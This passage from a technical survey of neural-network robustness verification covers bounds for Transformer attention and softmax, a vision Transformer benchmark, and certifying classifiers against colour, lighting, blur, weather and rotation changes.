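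$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2)$$

They then replace the ReLU with a lower line of slope α between 0 and 1, which gives a single plane:

$$(1-\alpha)\,U_1+\alpha\,U_2$$

With α = 0 this is the plane that Shi and colleagues used, and with α = 1 it is the other plane. Every value in between also gives a valid upper bound, because a weighted average of two upper bounds is an upper bound. The lower planes combine in the same way.

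Mixing the planes can give a tighter bound than either one alone. Suppose the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the query is $x$ and the key is $1-x$. Their product never exceeds 0.25. The two upper planes are $x$ and $1-x$, and each reaches 1. Averaging them (α = ½) cancels the $x$ and gives a bound of 0.5 everywhere.

Liu and colleagues built two versions of their method, BuFFeT. The faster version picks α = 0 or α = 1 by the smallest-area rule for ReLUs, which compares the two ends of the ReLU's input range. However, their formula for this range always puts the ends equally far from zero, at plus and minus $(u_q-l_q)(u_k-l_k)$, so the rule always ties. Comparing volumes wouldn't help, since the two upper planes enclose the same volume over the box. The results of this version probably depend on how the program breaks ties, or on ranges tighter than the formula gives. The slower version starts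 with random values of α and tunes them all by gradient descent to raise the bound on the margin.

The experiments used ten Transformers that classify the sentiment of a text. Eight had one, two, three or six layers, with eight heads per layer and vectors of length 512. The other two were copies of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Half used SST, a set of film reviews, and half used reviews from Yelp. Accuracy was about 81% to 83% on SST and 91% on Yelp. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to find the largest ℓ1 change to one word's vector that the verifier could certify. The baseline was the verifier from 2020. The table gives average times on SST.

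| Model | Baseline | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

With one layer, all three methods certified similar radii. With six layers, the rule-based version certified up to 1.8 times the baseline's radius and the tuned version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The rule-based version sometimes did worse than the baseline.

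The tuned version did worse on only one task, but its random start wastes time. In one example, tuning took about 600 rounds to reach the baseline's margin. Starting from α = 0 and keeping the best result would guarantee a margin at least as good as the baseline's. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar start as future work. They did not compare BuFFeT with α-CROWN, which also tunes its relaxations.

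The paper reports certified radii, not the share of texts certified at a fixed radius. Each radius limits the change to a word's vector, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region within that radius may contain few meaningful words. A radius 3.6 times larger may therefore protect against few or no additional word changes.

### Why softmax bounds become loose

A verifier can treat softmax as exponentials followed by a sum and a division. For two tokens whose scores each lie between 0 and 1, the first token's weight ranges from $1/(1+e)\approx 0.269$, when its score is 0 and the other is 1, to 0.731, when the scores are reversed.

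With intervals, each exponential lies between 1 and 2.718, and their sum lies between 2 and 5.437. Dividing the first exponential by the sum gives a range from 0.184 to 1.359. The upper limit is impossible, because a softmax weight can't exceed 1. It results from using 1 for the first score in the numerator but 0 for the same score in the denominator.

Linear bounds capture part of this dependence but still lose precision at each step. If the verifier bounds each exponential and the reciprocal of their sum with the best line, and the product with a single McCormick plane, the upper bound is at best 1.04.

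Exact limits on each weight would not solve the problem either, because the next layer uses a combination of the weights, and separate limits ignore the fact that the weights sum to 1. For example, if both tokens have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but adding the separate limits for the two weights gives a range from 0.54 to 1.46.

### Minimising a weighted softmax exactly

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, bound the combination directly. When CROWN's backward pass reaches an attention layer, it has a coefficient $c_j$ for each softmax weight and a range for each score. For $K$ tokens, the verifier then needs the smallest value of

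$$F(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}c_j\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}\qquad\text{for } l_j\le s_j\le u_j$$

Writing $y_j$ for $e^{s_j}$ turns this into an ordinary weighted average of the coefficients, $\sum_j c_jy_j/\sum_j y_j$. To see why the minimum lies at a corner of the box of scores, hold every $y$ fixed except $y_i$. The average becomes

$$\frac{c_i y_i+A}{y_i+D}$$

where $A$ and $D$ are constants and $D$ is positive. Its derivative is $(c_iD-A)/(y_i+D)^2$. The numerator does not contain $y_i$, so the average only rises, only falls or stays constant as $y_i$ grows. The verifier can move $y_i$ to one end of its range without increasing the average, and then do the same for every other score.

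Most of the $2^K$ corners cannot give the minimum. Let ρ be the smallest possible average. Giving more weight to a coefficient below ρ would lower the average, so at the minimum, tokens with coefficients below ρ must have their highest scores. Likewise, tokens with coefficients above ρ must have their lowest scores, and those with coefficients equal to ρ can have either. The value of ρ is not known in advance, but it can split the sorted coefficients in only $K+1$ ways, so the verifier computes the average for each split and keeps the smallest.

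With coefficients 1 and 0 and scores between 0 and 1, this gives the exact minimum from before, 0.269. With coefficients 0, 1 and 3 and the same score ranges, there are four candidates instead of eight corners:

| Tokens at their highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.333 |
| The one with coefficient 0 | (0 + 1 + 3)/(*e* + 2) = 0.848 |
| Those with coefficients 0 and 1 | (0 + *e* + 3)/(2*e* + 1) = 0.888 |
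| All | 1.333 |

The minimum is 0.848, which lies between the coefficients 0 and 1, as the argument requires. For 49 tokens, the method checks 50 candidates instead of about 563 trillion corners. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows as $K\log K$.

No method that uses only the coefficients and separate score ranges can give a better bound. These ranges don't capture how the scores are related. If two scores both equal the same input $x$, for example, the weights are always ½, but separate ranges from 0 to 1 still allow a weight of 0.269. The method also finds the worst case for each token's attention separately, and there may be no input that produces all these worst cases together.

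Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi put the method into a CROWN-style verifier called Vertex-CROWN. They first tested it on small networks that split an MNIST digit into 16 or 49 patches and apply attention to them. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each verifier certified.

| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
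| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The large gains are on the easy task of telling a 0 from a 1. With all ten digits, the verifier still failed on most images.

They also tested complete Transformer blocks, in which attention is followed by a skip connection and ordinary layers. For these blocks, they computed both CROWN's bound and the new one and kept the larger. On a Fashion-MNIST model with an accuracy of 70.8%, this raised the certified share of all test images from 45.6% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01, and from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02. Combining the bounds is slower than using CROWN alone, because the verifier also has to bound the scores, the values and the layers after the attention.

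On some small attention networks, Vertex-CROWN also did better than methods that search for much longer. At ε = 0.05 on one of them, it certified 62.5% of cases in well under a second each, while a branch-and-bound verifier certified 50.0% with up to ten minutes per case. α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds per case and usually certified about as many cases as Vertex-CROWN or fewer, but it did better on a block with a skip connection.

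Longer sequences remain difficult to verify. On artificial attention problems at ε = 0.02, Vertex-Softmax certified 18% of the cases with four tokens, 5.3% with eight and none with 32 or more. An older method that bounds softmax with convex functions certified fewer at every length where either method certified any. The softmax step was exact for the given ranges, so the remaining looseness came from other parts of the verifier.

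### The vision Transformer benchmark

The 2026 verification competition included two vision Transformers for CIFAR-10 photographs. Ladner and colleagues give these details:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark as part of its work on GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method for general nonlinear functions. The team kept the networks small, at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because Transformers are hard to verify. It also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, so the networks divide it into only four or 16 patches.

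The task is to prove that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255, a single brightness step. The team removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, and images that a basic CROWN-like method could certify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network and set a limit of 100 seconds per image.

| Tool | Proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
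| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

Because of this selection, α,β-CROWN's score of 123 out of 200 does not measure the share of ordinary photographs it can certify. ACT's 200 proofs may be correct, but they need an independent check. The competition detects a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, and the selection removed nearly all images where one was likely. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness errors. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and it settled only 24.5% of the queries on a set of convolutional networks where α,β-CROWN settled 80%.

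Models in practical use are much larger than the benchmark's networks. The smallest standard model in the paper that introduced vision Transformers has about 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than two million times as many as the benchmark's networks. The difficulty of a proof also depends on how many inputs can change, and by how much. For example, BuFFeT can certify TinyBERT, which has about 14.5 million parameters, against small changes to one word of its input.

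### What researchers certify about larger language models

Most guarantees for large language models concern something other than the network's full computation. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi give several examples. Erase-and-Check, from 2024, certifies a safety filter placed in front of a model. It deletes tokens from a prompt and runs the filter on what remains, so if the filter would catch a harmful prompt, an attacker can't hide that prompt by adding up to a fixed number of tokens. The certificate doesn't cover the language model's response. Other methods sample prompts from a chosen distribution and give statistical guarantees about the responses, which allow for rare failures. Runtime monitors such as AgentSpec enforce explicit rules on a model's actions while it is in use.

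*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds part of a language model's internal computation. It certifies how individual attention heads in GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, behave when their inputs change slightly. One test covered 480 cases in the second of the model's 12 layers, combining 12 heads with eight positions in each of five texts. At ε = 0.001, the paper's method certified 47.9% of these cases by one of its criteria, while CROWN certified 0.2%. In the first layer, at ε = 0.005, CROWN again certified 0.2% and interval arithmetic certified 8.5%, although CROWN had done better on smaller models.

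Not all of the percentages are comparable. In the same first-layer test, the paper's method certified 85.4% by another criterion, while only 44.8% appeared stable under sampling and attacks. A sound method can't certify a case that an attack has broken, so these two figures must describe different properties. None of the certificates proves that GPT-2's next predicted word stays the same. To prove that, a verifier would have to carry its bounds through the remaining ten layers and compare the scores of about 50,000 possible tokens.

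## Colour and lighting changes written as extra layers

Small norm balls do not cover changes of colour or lighting, which can alter every pixel by a large amount. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, showed that such changes easily fool a classifier. They define a *semantic adversarial example* as an altered image that a person still recognises as the same object but the network classifies differently, however much the pixel values have changed.

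Their attack describes each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue channels). It adds one random number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation. It leaves the value unchanged, which preserves outlines and shading. The attack tries up to 1,000 such pairs of shifts per image, starting with small changes in saturation.

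On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift was enough to make the network misclassify more than 14% of the images. A network trained to resist small pixel changes did only slightly better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted images raised the accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but this figure only covers the shifts that the search tried.

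### Why tests and pixel ranges are not enough

Hue varies continuously, so testing many shifts proves nothing about the ones in between, as with the simulated encounters for ACAS Xu. A proof based on tests would also need a limit on how much the network's scores can change between neighbouring test points.

A verifier for norm balls can prove robustness to hue shifts by bounding how far a shift can move each pixel, then certifying the set in which all pixels vary independently within those bounds. This is sound but usually far too conservative, because the set also includes images that no hue shift could produce.

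Take an image with two pure red pixels, each with red, green and blue values of (1, 0, 0). On a scale where the colour wheel has a length of 6, a hue shift of $e$ between 0 and 1 turns both pixels into (1, $e$, 0). Suppose the network's margin is

$$G_1-G_2+0.1$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two green values. Both equal $e$, so the margin is always 0.1 and no shift in this range changes the answer. If each green value can vary separately between 0 and $e$, the worst case is $G_1=0$ and $G_2=e$, which gives $0.1-e$. The proof fails at $e=0.1$, a shift of only 6°, because of an image that no hue shift can produce.

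### Making the shift the input

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, keep the pixels linked by placing the colour change inside the network. Their method, Semantify-NN, adds a *semantic perturbation layer* $g_x$ in front of the classifier $f$. The layer contains the original image $x$ as constants, takes the shift $e$ as its input and outputs the altered image. The property to prove becomes

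$$\min_{|e|\le\delta}\ \min_{j\ne c}\ \big[f_c(g_x(e))-f_j(g_x(e))\big]>0$$

This has the same form as the usual robustness property, except that the network is $f\circ g_x$ and its input is one number instead of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The certified radius is the size of a shift, which a person can interpret directly.

In the two-pixel example, the layer computes $G_1=e$ and $G_2=e$. A backward pass gives $e$ a coefficient of 1 from the first pixel and −1 from the second, so the coefficients cancel and leave the exact margin of 0.1.

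Any verifier with bounding rules for the operations in $g_x$ can do this without changes to the classifier. The idea was not entirely new, since *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) also cites a 2018 paper by Kouvaros and Lomuscio for it.

### Building the hue layer from ReLUs

Semantify-NN describes colours by hue, saturation and lightness. Lightness is the midpoint between a pixel's largest and smallest channel values. Hue runs from 0 to 6, with red at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2, cyan at 3, blue at 4 and magenta at 5, so one unit is 60°.

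Let $m$ be the pixel's smallest channel value and $d$ the difference between its largest and smallest. A hue shift changes neither of them. It only changes how much of $d$ each channel receives:

$$R'=m+d\,\phi_R(h'),\qquad G'=m+d\,\phi_G(h'),\qquad B'=m+d\,\phi_B(h')$$

Here $h'=h+e$ is the shifted hue. The three functions φ consist of straight pieces:

| Shifted hue | $\phi_R$ | $\phi_G$ | $\phi_B$ |
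|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | rises to 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | falls to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | rises to 1 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | falls to 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | rises to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0 | falls to 0 |

A ReLU can produce each bend. Write $\sigma_i(x)$ for ReLU($x-i$), which is zero up to $i$ and then rises with slope 1. Adding it raises the slope by 1 from $i$ onward, and subtracting it lowers the slope by 1. The red function starts at 1, turns downward at 1, levels off at 2, turns upward at 4 and levels off at 5. This gives the first formula, and the others follow in the same way:

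$$\phi_R=1-\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_4-\sigma_5$$

$$\phi_G=\sigma_0-\sigma_1-\sigma_3+\sigma_4,\qquad \phi_B=\sigma_2-\sigma_3-\sigma_5+\sigma_6$$

A dull red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has $m=0.2$, $d=0.6$ and $h=0$. A shift of 0.5 makes $\phi_G=0.5$, so the green value rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the pixel turns orange. The verifier uses $m$, $d$ and $h$ only as constants, so the awkward conversion from red, green and blue happens before verification and needs no bounds.

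These formulas are correct only for shifted hues between 0 and 6, because they do not repeat when the colour wheel starts again. Shifting a pixel of hue 5.8 by 0.5 gives 6.3, which is the same colour as 0.3, so $\phi_G$ should be 0.3, but the formula gives 0. Likewise, shifting pure red by −0.5 should add blue, but the formula leaves the pixel red. A certificate computed this way would cover the wrong images. One remedy is to repeat the pattern of bends for a second turn of the wheel, which for green means adding $\sigma_6-\sigma_7-\sigma_9+\sigma_{10}$. For negative shifts, the user can start from $h+6$, which is the same colour as $h$.

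If a pixel's hue crosses no bend within the range of shifts, each ReLU the layer applies to that pixel is always active or always inactive, so the layer adds no error there. Pixels whose hue does cross a bend need the usual bounding lines.

### Saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast

Changing the saturation moves all three channels away from the lightness $l$ or towards it. If $s$ is the original saturation, the new red value is

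$$R'=l+\frac{R-l}{s}\,\big(\sigma_0(s+e)-\sigma_1(s+e)\big)$$

The two ReLUs keep the new saturation between 0 and 1. The pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) has $l=0.6$ and $s=0.5$, and raising its saturation to 1 gives (1, 0.2, 0.2). A grey pixel has $s=0$ and no hue, so the formula would divide zero by zero. The implementation needs a rule for this case, such as leaving grey pixels grey.

A change in lightness needs two functions of the new lightness $l'=l+e$:

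$$R'=\frac{R-l}{1-|2l-1|}\,\phi_1(l')+\phi_2(l')$$

The second function, $\phi_2=\sigma_0(l')-\sigma_1(l')$, keeps the lightness between 0 and 1. The first rises from 0 at black to 1 at a lightness of 0.5 and falls back to 0 at white, since black and white have no room for colour. Mohapatra and colleagues define it correctly, but the ReLU form they print equals 0 at a lightness of 0.5 and 1 at black, the reverse of the definition. The correct form is

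$$\phi_1(l')=\sigma_0(2l')-2\sigma_1(2l')+\sigma_2(2l')$$

With the printed version, pure red would turn into mid-grey even at a shift of zero. Anyone programming such a layer can catch this kind of mistake by setting the shift to zero and checking that the original image comes out. Comparing the layer's output with an ordinary image editor's at several other shifts would also reveal the wrap-around error in hue.

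Brightness and contrast are simpler. A contrast change $e_c$ multiplies every pixel value $x$ and a brightness change $e_b$ is added to it, after which two ReLUs cut the result off at 0 and 1:

$$x'=\sigma_0\big((1+e_c)x+e_b\big)-\sigma_1\big((1+e_c)x+e_b\big)$$

The expression inside the ReLUs is linear because $x$ is a constant. If the pixels can also have independent noise, the expression is no longer linear, because the contrast multiplies a value that varies. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) combines noise with brightness in one query but fixes either the image or the contrast, because verifiers typically support only linear operations in these extra layers. A tool with a rule for products, such as auto_LiRPA, could let both vary, but its bounds would be looser.

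### How much the layer helps

Mohapatra and colleagues tested Semantify-NN on networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. For each network, they used 200 random images, each with a random rival class. They used CROWN to certify fully connected networks and CNN-Cert for convolutional ones. The CIFAR-10 networks were 60% to 70% accurate, and the traffic sign networks were 94% to 95% accurate.

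The table compares four ways of certifying the same change. "One ball" gives all pixels the same range, and "own ranges" gives each pixel the range the shift allows it. The next two columns use the extra layer, first in a single pass, then with *input splitting*, which certifies parts of the range separately. The attack is a grid search over the shift. All figures are averages.

| Network | Change | One ball | Own ranges | Layer | Layer, split | Attack |
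|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | Hue | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Hue | 0.0067 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 | Hue | 0.01477 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | Saturation | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Saturation | 0.00348 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
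| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 | Saturation | 0.00951 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | Lightness | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Lightness | 0.00096 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 | Lightness | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

In degrees, the first row rises from 0.2° with one ball to 1.7° with separate ranges, 21° with the layer and 58° with splitting. The attack succeeded at 87° on average. For the traffic sign network, the certified hue shift averages 139°, more than enough to turn red into green.

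The paper reports that the layer alone gives certificates two to three orders of magnitude larger than the baselines, but in its tables the gain is about 40 to 110 times over one ball and about 8 to 60 times over separate ranges. The gain reaches several hundred times only on some networks and only with splitting. The printed improvement column is unreliable. Its first row gives 51, but 0.974 divided by 0.028 is about 35. The 51 comes from dividing the attack's 1.456 by 0.028 and subtracting one.

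With splitting, the certified radius was within 10% of the attack's value in every row except the first. The gap was far wider for CROWN's ℓ∞ radii. The true radius is much easier to narrow down for colour shifts because a single number describes each shift, so a verifier can divide the range finely and an attacker can search it thoroughly.

There is another reason to split the range of hue shifts. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a linear-bound verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every average of those images. The average of red and its opposite, cyan, is grey. A single pass over half the colour wheel would therefore have to certify washed-out images that no hue shift produces, and it would fail if the network got any of them wrong.

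The traffic sign network that Mohapatra and colleagues trained on shifted images had a certified hue radius of 2.407, compared with 2.310 for the old network. The attack needed a shift of 2.474 to fool the new network, up from 2.388. Because the new network's certified radius (2.407) is larger than the shift that fooled the old network (2.388), the new network was slightly more robust to hue shifts on average.

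### Colour certificates for larger networks

The extra layer can take up too much memory when images are large. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, calculate that a fully connected version would need more than 60 GB for the 224 × 224 images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Nearly all of its weights are zero, because a pixel's new colour depends only on its old one. Their verifier, VeeP, therefore stores such layers in sparse form. It also uses the results of earlier steps to predict how much of the range it can certify next.

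VeeP's evaluation used networks trained to resist small pixel changes. For each image, a grid search first found the smallest colour change that altered the network's answer. The table shows how much of the range up to that change VeeP certified.

| Network | Change | Smallest harmful change found | Share certified | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | Hue | 3.36 | 99% | 27.5 |
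| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | Saturation | 0.83 | 98% | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | Lightness | 0.39 | 100% | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, small AlexNet | Hue | 0.99 | 78% | 40.6 |
| ImageNet, small AlexNet | Lightness | 0.16 | 93% | 64.8 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | Saturation | 0.56 | 100% | 67.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | Lightness | 0.32 | 93% | 162 |

AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012. The version used here has 600,000 neurons and replaces the pooling layers, which the underlying verifier did not support, with convolutions. The figures for the full AlexNet cover only ten images, and computing them required eight graphics processors. Still, a lightness change of 0.3 is clearly visible, unlike the changes that CNN-Cert certified on Tiny ImageNet.

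Results were weaker for a network that estimates an object's position and orientation. The method in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) could handle contrast changes of 1% and brightness changes of 2/255, and larger changes took longer to verify.

### Blur, haze and weather as blends of two images

Some changes need no ReLUs in the extra layer at all. *DeepCert* (2021) models haze by mixing each pixel with a fog colour $C$:

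$$x'=(1-e)\,x+e\,C$$

For a fixed original, the altered image is linear in the strength $e$. The altered images lie on a straight line between the original and a uniform fog, so the set of altered images already contains the averages of them that a linear-bound verifier includes.

Blur has the same form. A blurring filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a filter that leaves the image unchanged has a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere. Brückner and Lomuscio move gradually from the second filter to the first. Because convolution is linear, they can apply both filters to the image in advance and blend the results:

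$$x'=(1-z)\,x+z\,(x*P)$$

Here $P$ is the blurring filter and $z$ is the strength. For a 3 × 3 box blur, which averages nine pixels equally, the centre weight falls from 1 to 1/9 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. The same construction works for sharpening and camera shake in a given direction.

Brückner and Lomuscio certified these changes on ResNet18, a residual network with 11.7 million parameters. The table shows how many of 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images they certified for all strengths up to the limit.

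| Filter | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur, 3 × 3 | 46 | 43 | 32 |
| Box blur, 9 × 9 | 46 | 37 | 10 |
| Motion blur at 90°, 9 × 9 | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Sharpening, 9 × 9 | 46 | 43 | 40 |

The verifier found a counterexample for every remaining image, so it settled every case. A 9 × 9 box blur removes much of the detail in a 32 × 32 image, so the network's frequent failures under that blur are unsurprising.

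They compared this with an older method that lets each pixel take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels. That method covers every blurring filter of the given size, but it certified nothing on any of the networks they tried, even with 3 × 3 filters.

A blend can also represent weather for which no good formula exists. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verified small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. From the same points on the road, they rendered one image in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two:

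$$x(s)=x^{\text{clear}}+s\,\big(x^{\text{cond}}-x^{\text{clear}}\big),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

They had first tried a physical formula for fog. Its images matched the simulator's fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the rendered fog. A haze certificate may therefore be weak evidence of how a network behaves in fog, even if the formula produces convincing pictures.

Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN on 16 parts of the strength range at each point on the route, then averaged the worst steering deviations. They compared this average with the deviation that would push the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. They chose 1.85 seconds to fit the highway results, so the method's correct predictions for all the highway tests are weaker evidence than its results on a second road.

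On that second road, a network trained only in clear conditions stayed within the tolerance at full strength, reaching 0.69 times the allowed deviation in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. At intermediate strengths it exceeded the tolerance, reaching 1.01 times the allowed deviation at $s=0.41$ in fog and 1.87 times at $s=0.60$ in low sun. Checking only the two rendered images would have missed this. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the car's leaving its lane on every lap in both conditions to these peaks, but the simulator rendered those laps at full strength, so the car never encountered the intermediate blends. The deviation at full strength must have been more harmful than the tolerance implied, perhaps because a car receives different images from those used in the proof once it starts to drift.

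The verifier also did not certify a second network, trained in all four conditions, for fog or night on this road, although the network stayed in its lane in both. The property let the strength change freely from one point to the next, and some such patterns did exceed the tolerance, whereas the simulator applies one strength to the whole route. The stricter property makes some sense for fog, which is patchy in reality, but a blend halfway between day and night does not necessarily look like dusk.

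### When the model of the change is wrong or too narrow

A certificate of this kind depends on how well the extra layer describes the real change. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, the researchers had a precise blur model from the sensor's manufacturer, but verifiers could not process its operations. The researchers therefore trained a small network to imitate the blur and placed it in front of the detector. They consider the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Strictly, the proof covers only the imitation, and to extend it to the manufacturer's model they would need a guaranteed limit on the imitation error and would have to add that much noise to the threat model.

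Blur controlled by a single parameter also covers only a narrow set of cases. In a 3 × 3 horizontal motion blur, the two outer weights must always be equal, while a real camera may shake unevenly. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives every filter weight its own variable and adds independent noise of up to 0.04 per pixel. This is still a linear layer, but with many more inputs. On five networks, the paper reports counterexamples in 65% to 99% of cases, compared with at most 53% for single-parameter blurs. These figures count only images that a similarity measure rated close to the original.

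Some of that difference may come from brightness. In the example for blur angles between 0° and 45°, 11 filter weights each vary between 0 and 0.2, and they need not sum to 1. The allowed images therefore range from completely black to 2.2 times as bright as the original. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 would remove these cases, and a verifier that accepts linear constraints on its inputs could enforce this.

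## Rotation, translation and occlusion

Colour and lighting changes alter every pixel in place. Shifts and rotations move the content to other pixels, and a patch hides part of it. Some of these changes have finitely many cases, such as a shift by whole pixels or a square patch of one fixed colour, but a rotation angle varies continuously, so the possible angles can't all be listed.

### Shifts and patches

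If a change can produce only a finite number of altered images, a user can run the network on all of them and get an exact answer without computing bounds. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for shifts and for square patches. A square patch can be placed on a 28 × 28 MNIST image in 7,714 ways, counting every size and position. The table gives the average certified changes and the run times.

| Network | Shift (pixels) | Seconds | Side of patch (pixels) | Seconds |
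|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 4.06 | 0.46 | 11.1 | 0.44 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 4.85 | 0.44 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 3.25 | 1.22 | 3.3 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4.53 | 0.86 | 3.4 | 0.66 |
| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 | 2.79 | 0.39 | 2.7 | 0.14 |

The paper's set of shifts, as printed, covers only one horizontal and one vertical direction. Including all four directions takes at most 57 × 57 = 3,249 images for MNIST, which is still quick to check. Combining every shift with every patch is harder, because it produces about 25 million images. Listing every image also fails for shifts by a fraction of a pixel and for patches whose contents an attacker can choose, such as a printed sticker.

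### Why rotation is hard to bound

To rotate an image, a program works backward. For each output pixel, it finds the point of the original image that ends up there. If $(i,j)$ is the output pixel's position relative to the centre, that point is

$$i'=i\cos\theta-j\sin\theta,\qquad j'=j\cos\theta+i\sin\theta$$

The point usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates by taking a weighted average of nearby pixels. Semantify-NN gives a source pixel a positive weight only while the point is less than one pixel away. As the angle changes, the point moves along a circle. If the point is ten pixels from the centre, it stays within one pixel of any given source pixel for at most about 11.5° of rotation. Over that range, the source pixel's weight rises from zero to at most 1, then falls back to zero.

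A straight line fits such a peak badly. To simplify, suppose the point moves in a straight line over three white pixels at positions 0, 1 and 2. At position $t$, the pixel at $k$ has weight $\max(0,1-|t-k|)$. The weights add up to 1, so the output pixel stays white, with a value of 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately can use the upper lines $1-t/2$, $1$ and $t/2$, which add up to 2, and lower lines of zero. This bounds the output pixel only between 0 and 2.

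### What one pass can certify

The theorem about averages of hue-shifted images applies to rotation too, so it limits what better lines could achieve. A pass that uses the same lines for a whole set of images also certifies their *convex hull*, the set of all their weighted averages.

The proof follows an average image $z=\sum_i w_i x_i$ through the network. The input to a first-layer neuron is linear in the image, so its value at $z$ lies between its values at the images $x_i$. That is inside the range for which the neuron's lines are valid. The linear bounds on the next layer therefore hold at $z$, and the same argument applies there. In the end, the verifier's bound on the margin, $g(x)\ge a\cdot x+b$, holds at $z$ as well. Since the verifier has shown that the right-hand side is positive for every $x_i$,

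$$g(z)\ \ge\ a\cdot z+b\ =\ \sum_i w_i\,(a\cdot x_i+b)\ >\ 0$$

Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two versions of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A good network should classify the average as an 8, but then no linear-bound verifier can certify both versions in one pass, however tight its bounds are. A verifier of this kind may therefore be unable to certify a wide range of angles without dividing it, even if the network classifies every rotated image correctly.

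### Explicit and implicit splitting

*Explicit splitting* divides the range into parts and runs a separate pass for each, like the input splitting used for colour changes. A few parts were enough for colour changes, but running time grows in proportion to the number of parts, and Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that rotation would need about 40,000 on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

*Implicit splitting* uses the parts to find tighter ranges within a single pass:

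1. Divide the angles into parts.
2. For each neuron in a layer, compute the range of its input separately for each part.
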